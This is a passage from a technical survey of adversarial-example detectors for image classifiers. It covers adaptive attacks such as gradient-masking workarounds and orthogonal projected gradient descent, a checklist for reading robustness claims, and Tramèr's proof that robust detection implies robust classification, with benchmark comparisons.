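Secrecy helped little. Images made on a copy of the extra-class network fooled the real one 98% of the time at an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended network. For Metzen and colleagues' detector, the attacker had the real classifier and a copy of the detector. Low-confidence images succeeded 84% of the time, and 28% more distortion raised this to 98%. (Carlini and Wagner give these two figures for MNIST, although they describe the detector as intended only for CIFAR-10, so the dataset name may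 be a slip.)

Carlini and Wagner rank trained neural networks used as detectors as the least effective of the ten defences they tested. They reason that if an image can fool one network, it can probably fool two. Such a detector also learns to recognise the images that one attack produced, whereas an attack on the classifier and detector together searches for images that look different to the detector.

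### Masked gradients

A defence masks its gradients when following them doesn't lead an attacker to adversarial images, even though such images exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes and a remedy for each:

- **A step without a useful gradient, such as rounding.** The attacker runs the step normally, but replaces it with a similar, differentiable function when computing gradients. The output of a squeezer resembles its input, so the attacker can simply pretend that the squeezer does nothing.
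- **Randomness.** The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as the attacks on dropout and on log-odds did.
- **A very long computation**, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function whose outputs the long computation leaves unchanged, and searches over $z$ instead.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven, including the local intrinsic dimensionality detector, relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

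Restoring a gradient doesn't guarantee a good attack. He and colleagues tried two attacks on a classifier that rounds MNIST digits to 3 bits. The simpler one was their search on the unrounded classifier, described earlier. The more elaborate one makes the problem differentiable by replacing each pixel with a probability distribution over the permitted grey levels. Both always succeeded, but the average distortion was 1.43 for the simpler attack and 5.72 for the elaborate one. Testing with only the elaborate attack would have made rounding seem four times as protective as it is.

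Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is stuck:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling within the distortion limit, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial images where gradient descent finds none.
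- A larger distortion limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, showed the second sign. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% on images transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 30%. They acknowledge that a defence that shows none of the signs may still mask its gradients.

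### Adaptive tests that fell short

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks grew from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. Almost all the original papers included an adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defence without needing new techniques. In their view, the original evaluations failed because of how the researchers had used existing techniques.

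A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Roth and colleagues did this when they tested their log-odds detector with the averaging attack built for dropout.

Another mistake was to choose a loss function that doesn't measure the attack's success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The plain sum $m + D$ is inconsistent, because even a perfect optimiser would return candidate A, which the detector rejects. Running such an attack for longer or repairing its gradients doesn't help.

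In their own attacks, they first read the defence's paper and code to guess which component it depends on. They then attack that component as simply as possible, and add complications only when the simple attack fails. Against detectors, they often make the adversarial image's hidden features match those of a clean image from another class, much as they matched logits to evade the log-odds detector.

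"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" found no single attack that would have broken all thirteen defences it tested, and concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A paper that tests its detector only against a standard attack, with a term added to its loss to evade the detector, may therefore have missed a much stronger attack.

### When fooling one model alerts the other

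In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that must fool the classifier and evade the detector with a limited amount of distortion. If an attack pushes the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label, it has used distortion on a goal it had already met, which they call perturbation waste. Tuning $\lambda$ may not prevent this, because the best value at the start of the search can be wrong by the end.

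At each step, the selective attack checks whether the classifier gives the target label. If not, it follows only the classifier's gradient, and if so, it follows only the detector's. Because it never adds the two losses, it doesn't need $\lambda$, but the steps can undo each other when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions.

Their orthogonal attack removes the part of each step that would affect the other model. If $a$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss for the target label and $b$ the gradient of the detector's score, a step to fool the classifier follows

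$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|_2^2}\,b$$

Take an image with two pixels, $a = (3,1)$ and $b = (-2,1)$. A small step of size $\eta$ against $a$ lowers the classifier's loss by $10\eta$ but raises the detector's score by $5\eta$. Here $a_\perp = (1,2)$, and a step against it lowers the loss by $5\eta$ and leaves the detector's score unchanged, at least for small steps. (The paper prints the projection the other way round, which in the usual notation would only rescale $a$.)

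They tested the orthogonal attack on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and the selective attack on all but the last, which was too slow to test twice:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training. Attacks tend to drift towards these patterns, and the detector recognises the resulting activations.
- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations.
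- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that processes a transformed version of the image.
- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table shows how often a targeted attack made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label and also evaded the detector. Each pixel could change by at most 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. The first three result columns are for a 5% false positive rate. The last column gives the success rate of the better of the two new attacks when the defender rejects half of all clean images.

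| Detector | Dataset | Earlier attacks | Selective | Orthogonal | Better attack, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense-layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | – | 98.8% | 54% |

With changes limited to 0.031 per pixel and a 5% false-positive rate, the attack had a 100% success rate against each of the four detectors, which caught none of the images. The honeypot and dense-layer teams confirmed that the images evaded their systems. The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small network trained on the same pixel statistics.

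The orthogonal attack did much worse than the selective one on dense-layer analysis, possibly because when the two gradients are almost opposite, removing the shared part leaves little useful direction to follow. An evaluator should run both. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

### Combining several detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped to make evasion harder by using several detectors at once. An attacker would then have to evade all of them with the same image, and a change that hides one artefact might expose another.

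He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three detectors that weren't designed to work together: Gong and colleagues' network, Metzen and colleagues' network, and kernel density. The combined system rejected an image if any of the three did. An attacker can treat it as a single detector whose score is the highest of the three, so the function $G$ above works unchanged. The average distortion rose from 0.11 on the undefended network to 0.18, a 60% increase, but people still couldn't see the changes.

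He and colleagues suggest that combining detectors adds little because images that evade one often evade the others. They made images against each detector separately and tried them on the other two:

| Images made to evade | Also evaded Gong's | Also evaded Metzen's | Also evaded density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | – |

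The figures support this only in part. Images made for either trained network nearly always passed the density detector, but most static attacks already passed it in Carlini and Wagner's test on this dataset. About half of the images made for one trained network also passed the other. The combination therefore stops many images made for a single detector, but it fails because the attacker can target all three together.

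Warren He and colleagues also attacked an MNIST defence by Abbasi and Gagné, which combines one classifier for all ten digits with twenty specialists, each trained on some of the digits, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of an attack. They added up the losses of every classifier trained on the target digit, and always obtained an image on which all of these classifiers agreed. The average distortion was 2.50, which they describe as 81% more than for a single classifier. That comparison probably overstates how much the defence helps, because it implies a single-classifier figure of 1.38, the same as in their untargeted attacks, and targeted attacks usually need more distortion.

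Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of a weak defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. For example, a network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack, while one with adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combined network had trained on images from a weaker attack, so it never learned to resist the stronger one.

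### How two detectors of 2026 were tested

A detector that reads a classifier's hidden layers stops working when the defender replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem. It summarises four layers as nodes of a graph and learns how the nodes relate in clean and adversarial images. When the classifier changes, it keeps the part of the detector that reads the graph and trains small networks to translate the new classifier's layers into the old format.

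In every test, the attacker knew about the detector. Averaged over three datasets, three changes of classifier, five amounts of training data and four attacks, the AUC was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, at 78.9% compared with 76.4%.

The comparison between the two detectors looks sound, but the attack was probably too weak to show how robust either one is. It maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss for the label "clean", with both weights fixed at 1. For three of the four attacks, the classifier's loss is cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. At a loss of 10, the classifier already gives the true label a probability of only 0.005%. Yet raising that loss to 15 still increases the objective, even if the detector's logit rises from 0 to 5, where the detector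 gives a 99.3% probability that the image is adversarial. Zhou and colleagues used a similar unweighted sum to test their batch detector.

The results by attack also show one of the warning signs, since the one-step attack was harder to detect than the three iterative attacks. It lowered the AUC to 83.6%, while they left it between 87.4% and 91.2%. The attack with the most steps, 100, was the easiest to detect. An objective that keeps rewarding a higher classification loss would produce this pattern.

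Another, less worrying explanation is that images that fail to fool the classifier may also look more normal to the detector. The classifier still labelled 9% of the attacked images correctly on average, and if most of these came from the one-step attack, it could have labelled up to 36% of that attack's images correctly. Running the selective attack and counting only images that fool the classifier would show which explanation is right. The paper gives no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

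Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) run a more informative test in another paper, *Learning to Verify*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to label adversarial images correctly. During training, they keep generating images that fool the classifier and mislead the current verifier. The detector's score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's label, so it rejects an image when that probability is low.

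Each test used 1,000 images from targeted attacks, all of which had fooled the classifier. The table shows detection rates at two fixed false positive rates, averaged over three training runs. Projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack had an $L_2$ limit of 3.0.

| Dataset | Joint attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
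|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 79.1% | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 64.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | Projected gradient descent | 80.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 71.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | Projected gradient descent | 79.9% | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 87.9% | 47.2% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the verifier missed about three fifths of the images from the kind of attack it had trained on. Two other attacks with the same per-pixel limit gave almost identical results. Against the $L_2$ attack, it caught 2.7% at a 5% false positive rate, while rejecting images at random at that rate would have caught about 5%, even though its AUC was above 50%.

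The $L_2$ attack could also make larger changes to 32-by-32 colour images, where changing every value by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distortion of at most 1.74, well below the $L_2$ limit of 3.0. STL-10 photographs are 96 pixels wide, so the same per-pixel limit allows a distortion of 5.2. If the test used them at full size, the $L_2$ attack was more restricted on those images, which would explain why the verifier did better against it.

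Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that when they attacked each detector directly within the per-pixel limit, the verifier still did much better than simpler detectors, including a version of Mahalanobis distance. They attribute most of the gain to training against adaptive attacks.

### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

1. **What the attacker knows.** The paper should state this along with a distortion limit in a named norm. Athalye and colleagues would grant every attacker at least the architecture, the training method and the ability to submit images.
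2. **When the attack was built.** An adaptive attack has to come after the final version of the detector. If the designers then change the detector, they need a new attack.
3. **What counts as success.** The attack succeeds only if the same image gets a wrong label and passes the detector. Look for detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the rate at 1%.
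4. **What the objective rewards.** Check whether an image that the detector rejects could score better than one that meets both goals, and whether anyone tuned the weights.
5. **Whether the attack was stuck.** Success should rise with the distortion limit and eventually reach 100%. One-step and transferred attacks should do no better than the white-box attack.
6. **How long the attack ran.** A limit of a few dozen steps protects nobody. If an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, the detector is no more robust.
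7. **How the paper combines several attacks.** If two attacks each evade the detector on a different half of the images, an attacker who tries both always succeeds. A paper that reports only the better average would put the success rate at 50%.
8. **Which images and norms it covers.** Results on MNIST often fail to carry over to CIFAR-10, and the verifier's results show how much the norm can matter.
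9. **Whether others can repeat it.** Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten defences because the designers had not released the code, even when asked.

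## What a robust detector would imply about robust classification

An adaptive attack takes skill and time to build, and if it fails, the attack may have been weak rather than the detector strong. Readers can check some robustness claims without running an attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to distortion $\epsilon$ yields a classifier robust to distortion $\epsilon/2$. This classifier may be too slow to use, but it would be at least as accurate as the detector. Researchers have measured the robustness of classifiers for years, so a claim about a detector is suspect if it implies a far better classifier than any known one.

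### The proof

A classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of clean images for which it gives the right label to every image within distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr defines a similar measure for a classifier and detector working together, which he treats as one system and calls a detector. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean images that meet two conditions:

- The detector accepts the clean image and labels it correctly.
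- The detector either rejects or correctly labels every other image within $\epsilon$.

Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector can't do well by rejecting everything.

The new classifier handles an image $\hat x$ in three steps:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
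3. If there is no such image, guess.

Take a clean image $x$ that meets both conditions, and suppose an attacker changes it into $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label is right, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within reach and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$ instead, but that image can't be far from the original:

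$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$$

The detector rejects or correctly labels every image that close to $x$. It accepted $x'$, so the label of $x'$ is right.

Suppose an image is a single pixel with a grey level of 100 and shows a dog. The detector accepts levels 98 to 102 as "dog", rejects the other levels from 92 to 108, and labels everything beyond those "cat", so it is robust to changes of up to 8 levels. If an attacker moves the pixel to 104, the classifier searches within 4 levels of it, from 100 to 108, where the detector accepts only images labelled "dog". If the attacker moves it to 105, the search also covers 109 and may return "cat". The guarantee doesn't cover this move because a change of 5 levels is more than half of 8.

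The proof still holds if the detector rejects some clean images. Suppose that out of 100 clean images, the detector rejects 5 and mislabels 3, and an attacker can get a wrong label past it on another 10. Its robust accuracy with detection is then 82%. The new classifier may fail on those 18 images, but the proof covers the other 82, so its robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ is at least 82%.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect one or two flipped bits but correct only one.

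Limits on classifiers therefore carry over to detectors. If no accurate classifier can be robust at $\epsilon$ on some task, no equally accurate detector can be robust at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's text gives the detector's distance as $\epsilon/2$, which looks like a slip, since his theorem halves the distance on the way from detector to classifier.)

### Checking a published claim

A claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The attacker and the search can each change a pixel by up to 4/255, so the total change stays within 8/255. At the time of Tramèr's paper, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

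Most papers report error rates instead of robust accuracy. Tramèr converts them by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had reported rates of 20%, 19% and 5% at an $L_2$ distortion of 4.0, which imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The implied figure may be higher because the subtraction can count the same image more than once. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distortion of 2.0.

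He checked 14 detectors, and 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best one available. The table shows the eight described in earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset | Distortion | Robust accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at half the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | $L_\infty$ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST | $L_2$ 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
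| Invariant checking | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Log-odds under noise | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | $L_2$ 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| PCA whitening | ImageNet | $L_\infty$ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Calling all of these "claims" is a little unfair. Many of the figures come from static attacks, but Tramèr reads them as worst-case estimates, and Ma and colleagues never presented LID as a defence. The rates may have been reported accurately, but the check shows that they are unlikely to hold against every attack. The PCA whitening comparison is also only approximate, because Hendrycks and Gimpel used Tiny-ImageNet rather than full ImageNet.

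The log-odds detector passes the check even though an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to 0%, so a claim modest enough to pass can still be false.

### The best robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, its top CIFAR-10 entry had 65.87% robust accuracy at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the best of 98 models, which reaches 93.6% on clean images. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Robustness still comes with lower accuracy on clean images, where the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%.

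*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) holds the record for robust accuracy. It gained 1.57 points over an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% by adding a step before each activation function. The step replaces any value close to its channel's average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could use. It also passes no gradient for those values, a known cause of masked gradients, so the 1.57-point gain deserves more caution than the original 73.71%.

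In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached the 73.71% by training a large network on 500 million mostly synthetic images. They predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90% however much data and computation go into training. Three members of the team also labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. Their average accuracy would be 90.46% if they labelled all the other images correctly. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class. The study is small, with only three people labelling, but it suggests that some changes of 8/255 alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows. A detector with more than 90% at 16/255 would imply a classifier that does better at 8/255 than people seem to.

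RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their robust accuracy at 8/255, but checking a detector at 8/255 requires a classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255. Robust accuracy can't rise as the allowed distortion grows, so the leading model's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between its 75.28% at 8/255 and its 93.6% on clean images. A 90% claim that looked implausible in 2021 may therefore be less implausible now, but a reader would have to run AutoAttack on the model at 4/255 to find out.

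Some of the old claims still exceed the records:

- The Mahalanobis figure implies 81% at 10/255, while no listed model exceeds 75.28% even at 8/255.
- The figure for invariant checking implies 96% at 2/255, while the most accurate of the 98 models reaches only 95.2% on clean images.

### Where the check doesn't apply

The theorem requires a detector that withstands every image within $\epsilon$. A detector can catch nearly all static attacks without meeting this requirement, so its detection rate on them implies nothing about classification. The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply to stickers or patches under their usual measure, the number of neighbouring pixels covered. A paper that reports only an AUC doesn't give enough information for the conversion.

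Even when the theorem applies, the search may be impossible to carry out. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to try. A robust detector could therefore exist even if nobody builds an equally robust classifier that runs in a reasonable time.

Tramèr doubts that the new classifier's extra computation explains the high robustness claimed for detectors. Adversarially trained networks already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. The new classifier uses the same training data as the detector and uses extra computation only when labelling an image, and nobody knows how to gain robustness by adding computation at that stage. Bartoldson and colleagues gained three points by using more computation in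 training, but they did so partly by generating more data.

A detector could also succeed by being hard to attack in practice. Images that evade it may exist within $\epsilon$, but attackers may be unable to find them. A defender might be satisfied with such a detector, but it isn't robust in Tramèr's sense, and it implies nothing about classifiers because the exhaustive search might return one of those images. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) uses proof techniques from cryptography to argue that attacks are hard against a server that returns only a label or an abstention, which is a narrower setting than a white-box attack. Without such an argument, it is difficult to tell whether a detector is hard to attack or only has masked gradients, which also stopped attackers until someone wrote a better attack.

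An evaluator trying to build the classifier can approximate the search by using gradient descent to look for an accepted image within $\epsilon/2$ of a rejected one. If the resulting image has the wrong label, it is an adversarial image within $\epsilon$ of the original that passes the detector, so the detector is not robust.

### Certified and adversarially trained detectors

Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, a defender can build a detector robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$. Suppose this detector accepted a mislabelled image $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of the original. Every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ would then have the same wrong label, including the one halfway to the original. But that image is within $\epsilon/2$ of the original, where the classifier is always right.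 (The halfway image exists for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, but not always for $L_0$, because an attacker who changes three pixels has no halfway point.)

This detector rejects many clean images, because its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. A version built from the leading CIFAR-10 model would have about 75% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, if AutoAttack finds every weakness, but it would also reject about 20% of the clean images that the model labels correctly.

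Certified defences make modest claims that fit the theorem well. They come with a mathematical proof for each image that no change within the limit can succeed, so a better attack can't lower their figures. Tramèr compares a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues:

| Detector's limit | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
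| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The detector covers twice the distortion at nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem predicts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification, where a defender could in principle test every nearby image. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues later gave such detectors several "reject" classes instead of one in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022). Adding the classes alone didn't work, so they changed the training to make the network use all of them, and they report a better balance between clean and certified accuracy.

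Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, built a fast approximation of Tramèr's reverse construction. They start from an adversarially trained classifier and use ten steps of projected gradient descent to search within about 1.4 grey levels of the input for an image that the classifier labels differently. If the search finds one, the detector rejects the input. They chose this radius so that the detector rejects about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

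By the halfway argument, if the detector accepts a mislabelled image 8 grey levels from the original, and its ten-step search hasn't missed a label change, every image within 1.4 levels of the accepted image has the same wrong label, so the classifier also fails 6.6 levels from the original. With this small search radius, a classifier that is robust at 6.6/255 therefore gives robust detection at 8/255, as long as the search never misses a label change.

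Chen and colleagues tested this consistency check and several other trained detectors against a collection of adaptive attacks, and counted an image as an error if any attack succeeded. The table gives robust accuracy with detection on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the third column, rejecting an image changed by up to 0.4/255 also counts as an error.

| Detector | 8/255 | 8/255, small changes must pass | 16/255 |
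|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 57.1% | 57.1% | 21.9% |
| Same kind of classifier, rejecting low confidence | 50.0% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| Confidence-calibrated training (CCAT) | 27.7% | 0% | 8.8% |

The detectors trained with changes of up to 8/255, so the last column tests them on larger changes than they had prepared for.

CCAT shows a weakness in the usual measure, which doesn't penalize a detector for rejecting a changed image. On MNIST, CCAT had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, and it rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. But for 99.3% of the digits, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel made CCAT reject the image. An attacker could use such changes to make a service refuse nearly every input. The CIFAR-10 test is less realistic because it used a change of 0.4 grey levels, which an ordinary 8-bit file can't store.

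A classifier that never rejects anything also counts as a detector under Tramèr's definition. The leading classifier of this kind scores 75.28% at 8/255, well above the consistency check's 57.1%, although the attacks and test images differed and Chen and colleagues started with weaker classifiers. Adding the check to the leading classifier couldn't lower its score, because any correctly labelled clean image that the check rejects has a mislabelled image within 1.4 grey levels and so already counts as a failure at 8/255.
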